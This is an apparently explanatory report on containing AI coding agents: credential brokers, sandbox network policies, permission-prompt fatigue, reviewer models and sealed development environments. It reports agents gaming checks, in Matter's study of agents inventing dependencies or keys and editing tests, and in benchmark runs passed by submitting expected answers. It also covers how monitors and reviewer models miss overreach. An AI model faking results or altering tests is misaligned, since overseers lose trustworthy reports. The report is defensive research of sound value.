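OpenAI offers nearly the same system for its hosted agents. It keeps one list of servers the sandbox may contact and another of servers that may receive a particular secret. The invoicing agent could then contact both PyPI and GitHub, but the GitHub token would go only to GitHub. When a team replaces a key, Anthropic's running sessions pick up the new one, while OpenAI's keep using the old one until the team starts a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it at GitHub or stop a running session, so a team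 that suspects a leak has to do both separately.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested whether the company's own broker keeps the secret hidden. Code in the sandbox successfully made a GitHub request that required a login, without having a key. They found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in any of the 12 usual file locations they checked. Three outside services that repeat whatever they receive showed no credential, and an unrelated service refused a request because the request included no login.

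All 16 checks had the expected result. This is good evidence that the broker blocked the most obvious leaks, but the study didn't cover cases such as redirected requests or renewed tokens. One connection failed because the broker put the key for FRED, a source of economic data, in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address.

A broker reduces the risk from excessive permissions much less than the risk from exposed secrets. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In their judgment, a broker reduced the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. If a token grants write access to every repository, an agent can still write to all of them when a broker attaches the token to its requests.

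*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for agents in healthcare and says that an attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but can't obtain the keys. The broker limits where requests can go, how many can be sent and how large they can be. These limits can slow an attacker down, but one small request is enough to delete a database.

A broker can also narrow a credential's power if it examines what each request does. Zhao points out that limiting a GitHub token to GitHub's server isn't enough, because the same server lets an agent publish private code as a public snippet. The broker in Aegis OS therefore checks the type of request and the beginning of its path as well. For example, one rule lets the agent read and post under a single organization's repositories. Someone has to write these rules, which requires predicting what the task will need, as with any other permission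 list.

### Tools that need the secret itself

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that placeholders work with most command-line tools that send their key in an HTTP request, and names Notion's and Sentry's among them. They fail when a program has to do more with the secret than send it:

| What the program does | Why a placeholder fails | What a team can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Signs requests with the key, as AWS tools do | The signature is wrong because the program computed it from the placeholder | Run the operation outside the sandbox |
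| Checks the key's format when it starts | The program may reject the placeholder | Choose a placeholder in the right format |
| Exchanges the key for a session token | The real session token comes back into the sandbox | Make the exchange outside and store the resulting token in the vault |
| Uses a protocol other than HTTP, as PostgreSQL does | The proxy replaces placeholders only in HTTP requests | Use a disposable database with its own password |

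The first row applies to the invoicing agent, because Terraform signs its requests to AWS. The credentials in Anthropic's February exercise were also AWS keys, so a placeholder could not simply have replaced them.

For signed requests, OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the developer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. The invoicing company could offer one tool that previews a Terraform change and another that applies it after a person approves. This works well for a few known operations, but each new one needs more code. The company could also put an AWS credential in the sandbox. The agent could then learn the secret, but it would expire soon and be restricted to the bucket and the backend's role.

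Anthropic describes similar tools for other services, including Git. They avoid decrypting the agent's traffic, which a proxy must do before adding a key to an encrypted request.

SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on a remote server, also needs a different method, because the program proves its identity by signing data with a private key. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that Docker Sandboxes can keep the key on the host and let programs in the sandbox request signatures. The programs can't read or copy the key, but they can use it to log in to any server that accepts it and that the network policy lets them reach.

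In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) consider this too much power. In their prototype, the broker runs the SSH command itself and returns the output. Each grant names the server, the user and the beginning of the permitted command, and limits the number of arguments and the length of the output. The broker also checks the server's key, so nobody can redirect the command to an impostor. For HTTP requests, it can check that the body has an approved structure.

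This is the only broker here that strictly limits both risks for SSH. It works well for routine jobs, such as restarting the invoicing service, but much less well for debugging, because an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one.

### Gold's case for trusting agents with secrets

Gold accepts both risks to get more work done. Gold's agents can use SSH private keys, an email password and the key to a private network through a vault. They investigate outages, read logs, deploy fixes and check that the fixes worked. If the agents had no production access, Gold would have to do those steps personally.

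Gold compares giving an agent this much access with hiring a new colleague, who might install malware or fall for a phishing email but still gets the access the job requires. Gold also thinks the best current models are much harder to trick than earlier ones, and would not have given older models the same access. The argument covers only agents working on a trusted codebase. Gold calls it a "very bad idea" to open an unknown GitHub project with the same access.

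Gold's main objection to brokers is that hiding a credential from an agent doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it. An agent with full control of a production server can erase it without ever seeing the SSH key. Gold concedes that a broker can restrict access, make it easier to revoke and keep a record, but none of this helps if the agent still has full control.

Gold is right about the second risk, and Kenney and colleagues' ratings support this view. But hiding the key still helps, because a stolen SSH key can work from any computer for months, while an agent using a hidden key can do damage only during its session and through a channel the team can close.

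The claim that models are hard to trick is weaker support for broad access. Gold offers no measurements of the setup's safety and works at Clor, the company behind the vault. The February exercise used earlier models, and newer ones might refuse that prompt more often. But models that are better at ignoring instructions hidden in files and web pages may still obey a harmful instruction from the user. Damage can also happen without anyone tricking a model. Trusted codebases load outside libraries such as litellm, whose malicious version collected credentials, and the PocketOS deletion involved no attacker.

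The comparison with a colleague also supports giving the agent less access than Gold does. Many companies let a new engineer read production logs on the first day but not erase the server. Read-only access would cover much of the work Gold describes. The agent could then propose a fix, and a deployment pipeline could release it after a person reviews it, though this would add the waiting time that Gold wants to avoid.

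## What tighter restrictions cost in success, money and attention

Gold gives agents broad access so that they get more work done, but doesn't say how much work tighter limits would prevent. In *Permission Denied*, researchers at the company Accomplish AI measured this by giving the same agents the same tasks under looser and stricter rules, then comparing how many tasks each agent finished and how much it spent. They also released their tool, Boundary-Bench, so that other teams can run the same comparison.

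### Twelve agents under three policies

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 jobs that an agent does through a command line, such as compiling a program from source or setting up a Git server. An automated check then inspects the result. Each of the twelve agents was a model paired with a harness. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four Chinese models in a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2. Every agent tried every task three times under each of three policies, which made 9,612 runs in all:

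- **Open:** the agent runs as root, can contact any server and can write anywhere.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user and cannot become root. The network stays open.
- **Strict:** the agent is an ordinary user and also faces the limits below.

| | What the strict policy allows | What it refuses | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 205 domains, nearly all from the default list for Claude Code's cloud version | Every other domain | An HTTP 403 error |
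| Files | Reading everywhere; writing to the project folder, temporary folders and the agent's own caches | Writing to system folders or most of the home folder | A "read-only file system" error |
| Privileges | Running programs as an ordinary user | Becoming root, mounting filesystems, changing the firewall | An "operation not permitted" error |

Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they learned of each one from an ordinary system error.

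The strict policy still falls some way short of tight containment. It lets the agent read every file its account can access, which on a real laptop could include stored credentials, and the policy's allowlist includes storage that anyone can rent. The measured effects on success, money and attention therefore come from a fairly ordinary corporate setup, and a policy fitted closely to each task might have larger ones.

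### What the agents lost

All twelve agents finished fewer tasks under the strict policy, and all twelve spent more. These five show the range, with cost given for one pass through all 89 tasks:

| Agent | Success, open | Success, strict | Cost, open | Cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 |
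| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |

Under tighter restrictions, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose the most, by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by almost as much as Sonnet's, and its costs rose the least, by 16.0%.

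Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar success rates and costs in the open results. Under the strict policy, their success rates remain similar, but Grok costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that a team choosing between them from the open results would miss. Part of Grok's cost increase remains when it runs in a different harness. In Codex, its costs still about doubled under the strict policy, and its success rate fell by 13.9 points.

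Most of the drop in success came from removing root access. Averaged over the twelve agents, success was 73.7% under the open policy, 61.4% under the non-root policy and 59.4% under the strict policy, which added network limits. Those limits could have a larger effect on agents that keep root. The researchers tested them only after removing root, and an agent that can't install system software already has less use for the servers that supply it.

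### Where the extra failures came from

To find out which tasks could be done under the strict policy, the researchers looked for a permitted solution to each one. The benchmark's own reference solution still worked for 50 tasks. It broke for another 32, usually because it installed software as root or downloaded something from a blocked server, so the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy. The remaining seven tasks were impossible under the policy.

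On the 82 possible tasks, the outcomes changed as follows:

| Outcome | Open | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. They kept working until time ran out or they finished with a result that failed the check. This makes failure expensive for a team, which pays for the whole run and may have to find out for itself that the result is wrong.

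Nearly all the harm occurred on the 32 tasks whose reference solution had broken. Success on those tasks dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it dropped from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. On average, an agent's cost per task rose to 2.59 times its level under the open policy on the 32 tasks and to 1.14 times on the 50. The two groups were about equally hard under the open policy, so the difference is good evidence that the restrictions lowered success and raised costs.

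To see what the agents were spending money on, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under each of the open and strict policies. One task was to build CompCert, a C compiler. Luna succeeded about 84% of the time under either policy, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high under the strict one. The other task used Caffe, an older machine-learning framework. Under the strict policy, its success rate fell from 90% to 29% and its median cost tripled. The researchers read all 200 strict runs and found that almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, in which Luna abandoned the blocked route and built its tools from source or looked for substitute data.

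Some successful workarounds still failed the check. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. They built it correctly in the project folder, the only sensible place they could write to, but the check covered only the location where root would have installed it. Every run under the strict policy failed. After the researchers extended the check to the project folder, 80.6% of the strict-policy runs passed, compared with 97.2% under the open policy. The per-agent losses above come from the original checks, so they are slightly too high.

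Stan, a package for statistical modeling, was a harder case. The agents installed it and got the right estimates in nearly every run, but each set the package's location only in its own script, so other programs couldn't find it. The checks that started a new session therefore failed every time. In this case the failures were justified, because a colleague who opened the project would have had the same problem.

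### What the agents ran into

About a third of the strict runs with complete logs (675 of 2,051) hit at least one limit. Network limits were the most common, blocking requests in 500 runs. Privilege limits blocked something in 283 runs, and file limits did in 158.

Network refusals made up 90.5% of all refusals by count. Runs that tried to reach a blocked server had 10.5 refusals on average, and one had 171. The researchers estimate that 62% of network refusals were repeat attempts at a server that had already refused the same run. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so the agent didn't choose to make all of these repeat attempts.

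The limits also affected tasks very unevenly. Most of the reference solutions needed no outside domain, and five tasks accounted for about half of all refusals.

Some of these losses look avoidable. An agent can't tell from a bare HTTP 403 whether the server is down, the address is wrong or a policy forbids the connection. In the ActPlane tests, agents complied far more often when refusals came with an explanation. Listing the permitted servers and writable folders in the agent's instructions would probably prevent many repeat attempts, although *Permission Denied* didn't test this.

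### A permitted route that takes work to find

The study supports the claim that realistic environments resist containment, but in a weaker form than the four-premise argument suggests. That argument concludes that whoever sets the limits must either block some of the work or allow too much. In the study, a fixed policy written without regard to the tasks left a permitted way to complete 82 of the 89. For 32 of those 82, however, the policy blocked the usual way, and the agents had to spend extra effort finding another.

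The invoicing agent would meet the same problem when it installed Pango, because the normal command needs root. In their own solutions to similar tasks, the researchers got around this by downloading the Ubuntu packages as an ordinary user, unpacking them inside the project folder, and telling the program where to look. This works, but it takes many more steps than one install command, and someone would have to tell the next developer about it. A team could avoid this extra work by installing Pango before the agent started.

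Even the seven impossible tasks needed only small exceptions to the policy. Six required the agent to put something in a folder that the policy made read-only, such as a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh required a particular file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The researchers refused to make exceptions because they wanted one policy for every task. A real team could open a single folder or server for one job, though someone would have to notice the need and decide whether to allow it.

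Such a team can predict much of the cost without running an agent. Checking whether each task's reference solution still worked under the policy was enough to separate the expensive tasks from the cheap ones. An ordinary project has no reference solutions, but it has a setup script and a CI build. Running those under a proposed policy would show which steps break, and the team could fix them once instead of paying an agent to work around them in every session. This wouldn't catch needs that arise only with a new feature.

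These numbers may not apply to other kinds of work. They come from one benchmark, whose tasks often involve building or configuring whole systems, and a developer who mostly edits an existing web application would probably need root less. Each agent had only three tries per task, so small differences between agents mean little. Accomplish AI funded and ran the study. In 13 strict runs of one of the impossible tasks, agents "passed" by submitting the expected number even though they could not download the data, which shows a weakness of public benchmarks.

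The agents in the study are also dated. Leaderboards from Snorkel AI, a data company, already list Terminal-Bench 4.0 and successors to several of the models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Stronger models may find permitted routes faster, but the strongest agents in the study still lost seven to ten points, so the study gives no sign that capability alone eliminates the loss.

*Permission Denied* didn't test how much harm the restrictions would have prevented, so its results don't show whether the strict policy was worth a 7.4-point drop in success on the possible tasks.

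### What a high approval rate shows

Unlike a hard limit, a permission prompt lets the agent proceed as usual if a person approves. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and says that the more prompts users see, the less attention they give each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

Neither percentage proves that users had stopped reading. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.8%, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they push back on some things. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

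An experiment in the same post is much better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%.

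The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. But even when fresh, they approved roughly five in six, so asking less often would not by itself make people good reviewers. Reviewers need knowledge as well as attention to understand a shell command, as with the Prisma command called `diff` that erased a database.

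The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers who could lose a production database might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. Even so, real reviewers would have to do several times better before manual approval looked dependable.

### How prompts lead to looser settings

Users can also remove prompts by changing their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole language interpreter, such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

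*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behavior among Codex users at OpenAI. Some switched to full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing, and a "sizable minority" allowed every command that begins with `python`. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of a more detailed allowlist, partly so that agents would need the user less often.

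Users may turn off a policy that asks for approval too often, which can leave the agent with more authority than a looser policy they would have kept on. *Permission Denied* couldn't detect this drawback of tight rules because its agents had no user who could turn the policy off.

### Fewer prompts through a sandbox

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because commands inside it can run without approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%.

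The figure doesn't measure whether people read those 16 more carefully, or whether the agents got as much done. It also comes from Anthropic's own engineers, and a team whose work involves more outside services might save less. Some of the effort also shifts to maintaining the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

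In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by its own Codex agents, 9,280 ran in the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would interrupt its user 36 times. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 84%, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 9,280 actions would have caused a prompt without a sandbox.

### Letting a model answer the prompts

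Both companies now offer to have another model review the remaining requests. At OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user would have been interrupted three times instead of 720.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it allowed. In an earlier test on 10,000 of Anthropic's own tool calls, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so little work is lost.

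The 89% is probably too high as a general figure, because those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The earlier version missed 17% of real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the branch's history. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that their reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach, but that testers could mislead it.

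A reviewing model makes harmful actions less likely but doesn't reduce the agent's permissions. If the invoicing agent holds a credential that can delete the production database, the most damage it could do is the same with or without the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

OpenAI advises teams that see too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first" instead of training the reviewer to approve them. For the PDF export, that means giving the sandbox a package mirror and a disposable database, so that installing WeasyPrint and testing the migration no longer trigger prompts. The developer would then see few requests besides the one to change the bucket's permissions, and would be more likely to give it the careful reading it deserves if it were the third prompt of the day instead of the sixtieth.

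## Whether ordinary projects can be developed in a sealed sandbox

A package mirror and a disposable database remove most of the invoicing agent's reasons to leave its sandbox. If a team could remove the rest, it could cut the network connection and take away every credential. How close an ordinary project can get to this depends partly on what counts as "ordinary" and "development".

An ordinary project here is an application that uses outside libraries, has automated tests, needs at least one other running service such as a database, and has a deployed version that people use. It needs no special hardware. A sealed sandbox contains the project and its tools but has no outside network and no real credentials. "Sealed" describes only what the agent's commands and tools can reach, since the harness still has to exchange messages with the model.

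These definitions make the question testable. A tester can restore a project to its state before a change the team has already made, then give an agent the original request for that change in a sealed sandbox. The project passes if the agent can build it, run its tests and produce a working change. A stricter test would also require the agent to release the change and confirm that it works for users. Nearly all the favorable evidence concerns the easier test.

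### Four levels of sealing

| Level | What the agent can reach while it works | What someone has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Only the sandbox, which starts from a finished image | Put everything the task needs into the image |
| Sealed after set-up | Only the sandbox, once a set-up script has downloaded what the project needs | List the libraries and tools before the agent starts |
| Allowlisted network with brokered credentials | Named servers, through a proxy or tool that holds the keys | Choose the servers and limit each key |
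| Access to shared systems | Staging, production or anything else that other people depend on | Decide what the agent may change there |

The steps of the invoicing task need different levels:

| Step | Lowest level that suffices | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Write the feature | Sealed | None |
| Add the PDF library | Sealed after set-up | Someone has already chosen WeasyPrint and listed Pango |
| Add an export button | Sealed after set-up | Someone has already chosen the JavaScript library |
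| Change the schema | Sealed | The image includes PostgreSQL and some invented old invoices |
| Change the bucket permission | Allowlisted network with brokered credentials | The company has a test cloud account and a tool outside the sandbox that runs Terraform there |
| Try the export | Sealed | A local substitute for the bucket is good enough |
| Hand over the work | Sealed | A program outside the sandbox collects the changes and pushes the branch |

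If the agent has to choose the libraries itself, those two steps need an allowlisted network. Only applying the bucket change in production needs a shared system. Someone has to do the work of meeting each condition, though, and a team that skips this work will need a much looser sandbox for its project.

The company could run the whole task at the level its most demanding step needs, but the agent would then be connected to the cloud account even while editing a button. Splitting the task into sessions avoids this, but if the bucket test reveals a mistake in the export code, someone has to send the error back to the session that wrote the code.

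### Projects tested with the network off

People who build coding benchmarks have a practical reason to seal projects, because a test that depends on a live server may give a different result next month. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, made benchmark tasks from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. Their system, SessionFarmer, groups the recordings and code changes into episodes, each with one engineering goal. It then prepares an environment for each episode:

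1. A language model reads the recorded commands and proposes tools that the work needed but the project's own files may not declare, such as `sqlite3`. An automatic check discards any tool that doesn't appear in the recording.
2. An agent installs the project's libraries and these tools by trial and error and writes a Dockerfile.
3. SessionFarmer turns the network off and tries the environment on fresh copies of the project from before and after the developer's change. A basic check has to succeed on both copies. One chosen test also has to pass and another has to fail, which confirms that the test runner reports failures.
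4. If the environment fails, the agent can revise it twice.

This produced a working offline environment for 337 of 338 episodes, covering all 72 repositories that had reached this stage. Many episodes reused an environment from the same repository, so the fairer success rate is 155 of 156 newly built environments. The agent got 138 of those right on the first try.

The recordings yielded possible work from 197 repositories, and 61 of them (31%) reached the final benchmark. Sealing caused almost none of the losses. Of the rest, 125 repositories dropped out before SessionFarmer built any environments, many because their recordings contained no suitable task. Another 11 dropped out later because of problems with the task descriptions, the original code or the new tests.

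But the early screening also removed tasks that depended on outside credentials or on hardware that others couldn't reproduce. Lu and colleagues counted these together with trivial edits and other unsuitable work, so their figures don't show how much ordinary development needs a credential.

The recordings suggest that 79 of the 242 final tasks needed GitHub's command-line program and 16 needed tools for cloud services, deployment or secrets. An offline image can include these programs, but they can't connect to anything. The benchmark shows that a team can build and check these code changes offline, but some of the surrounding work in the same sessions probably needed a network.

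The public projects were fairly small, with a median of about 21,800 lines of code. Lu and colleagues also made 56 tasks from a single company codebase of 473,300 lines, so size alone doesn't rule out the method.

Sealed tasks can still be hard for agents. The best combination of model and harness solved 39.3% of the public tasks on a single attempt. Lu and colleagues didn't compare sealed and connected agents, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty came from sealing.

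### How often automated set-up works

SessionFarmer could learn from a recording of someone working on the project. A set-up agent usually has only the repository and has to work out which languages, libraries and system packages the project needs.

Setup mistakes often show up late. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DataHub, a project with Java, Python and JavaScript parts. An agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. That version had dropped an old hashing method that the project's front end needed, but nothing failed until the agent tested the front end seven commands later.

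Li and colleagues' system groups commands into stages, such as installing system packages, and saves a copy of the container after each stage passes a check. If a later failure seems to come from an earlier stage, the agent returns to the copy saved before that stage. At the end, it runs the complete script in a clean container. Repairs made by hand in a running container are of little use unless the agent also adds them to the script. When Li and colleagues left out that step, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 90.7% to 25.9%.

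Three other studies used different projects and definitions of success: *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025).

| Study | Projects | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, with GPT-5.4 | Four benchmarks of 40 to 420 projects | 80.0–94.0% | At least one of three attempts passed the benchmark's own check |
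| Zhou and colleagues | 100 Python projects | 92% | Separate agents looked for set-up faults and confirmed none |
| Chen and colleagues | 112 projects in nine languages | 75% | The first attempt ran the project's tests, according to a model that judged the result |
| *Multi-Docker-Eval* | Projects in several languages | 17–38%, depending on the model | The environment had tests that failed before a known fix and passed after it |

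The lowest rates are a year old and come from a stricter test. Li and colleagues' rates were 64–90% with only one attempt per project. Their set-ups cost an average of $0.18 to $0.45 per project and took 14 to 21 minutes, so a team could easily make several attempts.

Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Zhou and colleagues checked three older set-up tools and found that their reported success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points too high. With one tool, 90% of projects passed a check that only read the code for missing libraries, but 38% passed when the libraries had to load. None of the four studies required projects to work with the network off, so their rates measure how often an agent can prepare an environment. A team would still have to test that environment offline.

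### Why these samples are easier than average

All these benchmarks favor projects that someone can set up and check. Zhou and colleagues kept only projects with tests they could detect. Every project in one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks has a known working installation. Lu and colleagues used only repositories with permissive licenses for their public benchmark. A public project can rarely depend on a library from a company's private server, because outsiders couldn't build it. Li and colleagues warn that their benchmarks may not represent projects that need private credentials, paid services or complicated distributed deployments.

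Systems made of several repositories seem harder to set up. Zhou and colleagues tried 22 combinations, such as a server and its client, and fully set up six. Another 11 mostly worked.

The samples are harder than real life in one respect, because a company sets up its own project once, with help from people who already run it. An automated agent's failure on an unfamiliar repository therefore doesn't show that the project can't work in a sealed sandbox.

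When a private library is missing, an agent can still make the tests pass by inventing a replacement or changing the tests, which is worse than an obvious failure. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, made four small projects that each needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, such as one on a server inside a company's network. The tests could pass only if the agent did one of those two things.

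In one experiment, the agent invented packages in all 16 runs when it had no rule against doing so. With such a rule in its prompt, it still invented them in 15 of 24 runs. In an earlier trial on a real project, an agent that lacked a secret key made one up and changed the test to expect it.

The most effective remedy was to give the agent a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both in place, two models invented nothing in 16 runs in a simple harness that Matter wrote. One existing harness also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

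Matter's study is a small student project that used fairly inexpensive models, so stronger ones may behave better. It still shows why a team shouldn't accept passing tests as proof that a sealed environment is complete. The invoicing company could avoid the problem by installing any private libraries during set-up and checking that the agent's changes don't replace them.

### What Stripe and Spotify disconnected

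Engineers at Stripe, a payments company, give many small coding tasks to agents called minions. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer typically describes a task in the chat program Slack and gets back a branch ready for review. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of these changes a week. Agents write all the code in them, and people review it.

Each minion works on a devbox, a cloud machine with Stripe's code already loaded and development services running. Devboxes have no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe therefore lets minions use all the devbox's permissions without asking for approval.

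The minions are far from sealed, though. An internal MCP server offers nearly 500 tools for Stripe's own systems and outside services, which minions can use to read internal documents, look up tickets and search code. Each minion gets a small selection by default, engineers can add more, and a separate control system blocks destructive actions. In terms of the four levels, the minion's shell is close to sealed, but its tools reach shared systems through a controlled channel.

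Stripe had most of this long before it used agents. It had built devboxes for its human engineers, and it keeps a supply of them running so that a new one is ready within ten seconds. It also had more than three million automated tests.

The number of merged changes shows that isolated agents can do a lot of useful work, but not what share of Stripe's work suits them. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports over 1,000 minion changes a week, or roughly 4,400 a month, and over 57,000 other changes that engineers created with AI assistance in March. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts released changes and the second counts changes created. Much of the other work may also have happened on devboxes, since most Stripe engineers use them.

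Spotify's agent is closer to sealed. *Background Coding Agents* (2025) says that it runs in a container with few programs and "virtually no access to surrounding systems". Other software pushes the agent's code and talks to users on Slack. Spotify says it restricted the agent mainly to make it more predictable, with security as a secondary benefit. It also says that its agents often produce code that doesn't work when they have no automated checks to guide them.

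Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that the company also started with a platform, Fleet Management, which already automated much of the maintenance of its many code repositories. Spotify added the agent for more complicated changes. A team later used it to help move thousands of programs to new versions of the datasets they read, which Spotify estimates saved 10 weeks of engineering work. Such changes suit a sealed container because they follow a pattern and the team knows beforehand what they require.

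Both accounts come from companies describing their own successes, and neither measures how often an agent failed because it lacked access.

### Hosted agents that go offline after set-up

A company without a platform like Stripe's can rent some of what it provides. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent goes offline after set-up. It may still have access to documentation, because Codex can search an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains without giving the agent's commands a network connection.

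Anthropic's cloud sessions start in a fresh virtual machine with common programming tools installed. Users can choose among four levels of network access, including "None". Even at "None", the agent can use GitHub through a separate proxy, and any outside tools the user has connected still work because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. The agent's commands run offline at this level, but the agent isn't sealed unless the user also removes those tools.

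The firewall for GitHub's cloud agent has a similar gap. It covers only programs the agent starts from its shell, not set-up steps or MCP servers. To know how well a hosted agent is sealed, a team therefore has to check the agent's tools as well as its network setting.

Private libraries can also be hard for these services to handle. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user needed a GitHub token during set-up to download code from private repositories. The set-up script couldn't get the token, and the network was off by the time the agent started. The thread dates from an early version of the product, but any project with private libraries needs a set-up process that handles credentials reliably.

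### Work that doesn't fit inside

Neither a sealed sandbox nor a hermetic build can include deployment. An agent in the sandbox can write the deployment files and check their syntax, but it can't test whether the real cloud account will accept them without connecting to it.

An agent in a sealed sandbox can debug some production problems. If customers report that some PDFs are blank, a developer can remove personal details from the relevant logs and copy them into the sandbox, where the agent can try to reproduce the fault. This works well when the first set of logs contains the answer. Otherwise, the agent needs a setting or record that nobody thought to copy, and it must wait for the developer each time it has a new question. If the agent has many such questions, read-only access to selected production information may be more practical.

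A connection to a live service raises a similar problem. Suppose the invoicing company wants to let customers pay through a bank. The agent can develop against recorded responses, but the recordings don't change when the bank changes its service. A test account at the bank gives better evidence and needs only an allowlisted connection and a brokered key, but it may behave differently from the live service in ways that appear only with the first real payment.

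Older systems are hard to develop in a sealed sandbox because sometimes nobody knows what they depend on. Matter cites studies in which only 25% of the R files in a research archive ran the first time, and more than 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code and text) didn't record their outside dependencies. Research code is probably worse documented than a company's main application, but many companies have an old program that works on only one server.

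A team can sometimes seal such a program by copying the whole server into a virtual machine, without understanding how it was built. It should then remove credentials and customer data from the copy. Running the copy with the network off will produce errors that reveal some forgotten connections, but a connection that the program uses only once a year may stay hidden.

Small teams have less time to maintain a sealed sandbox. They can get a virtual machine from a hosting service and a first set-up script from an agent for less than a dollar, so they no longer need a platform department to get started. But someone still has to keep the sample data realistic, update the image when libraries change and notice when the local substitute for the storage bucket stops matching the real one. For a two-person company, setting up an allowlisted network and a disposable database may be a better use of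 time than sealing the sandbox completely.

In *Permission Denied*, a fixed policy that was not tailored to the tasks made only seven of 89 impossible, so the difficult cases don't show that most tasks need broad access. They are a reason to open one connection for the task that needs it, instead of connecting every session.

### Handing the final step to a person or pipeline

A defender of sealing could reply that the agent never needs to perform the step outside the sandbox. The agent can produce a change in the sandbox, a person can review it, and a pipeline can deploy it. Stripe and Spotify both work roughly this way, and the approach suits most new features.

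But the agent's code gains authority whenever it runs somewhere new. For the PDF export, the sequence might be:

| Where the code runs | Has a person read it? | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's sandbox | No | Invented invoices |
| The CI service, on the agent's branch | Often not | Whatever credentials the CI job holds |
| A colleague's laptop, to try the button | Perhaps | The colleague's files and logins |
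| Production | Yes | Customers' invoices and the storage bucket |

CI is the easiest stage to overlook. At Stripe, a coding agent called a minion pushes its branch, and CI runs the tests before an engineer decides whether to request a review. This saves reviewers from reading code that fails the tests, but CI then runs code nobody has read. CI jobs for unreviewed branches therefore need much the same limits as the agent, including no production credentials.

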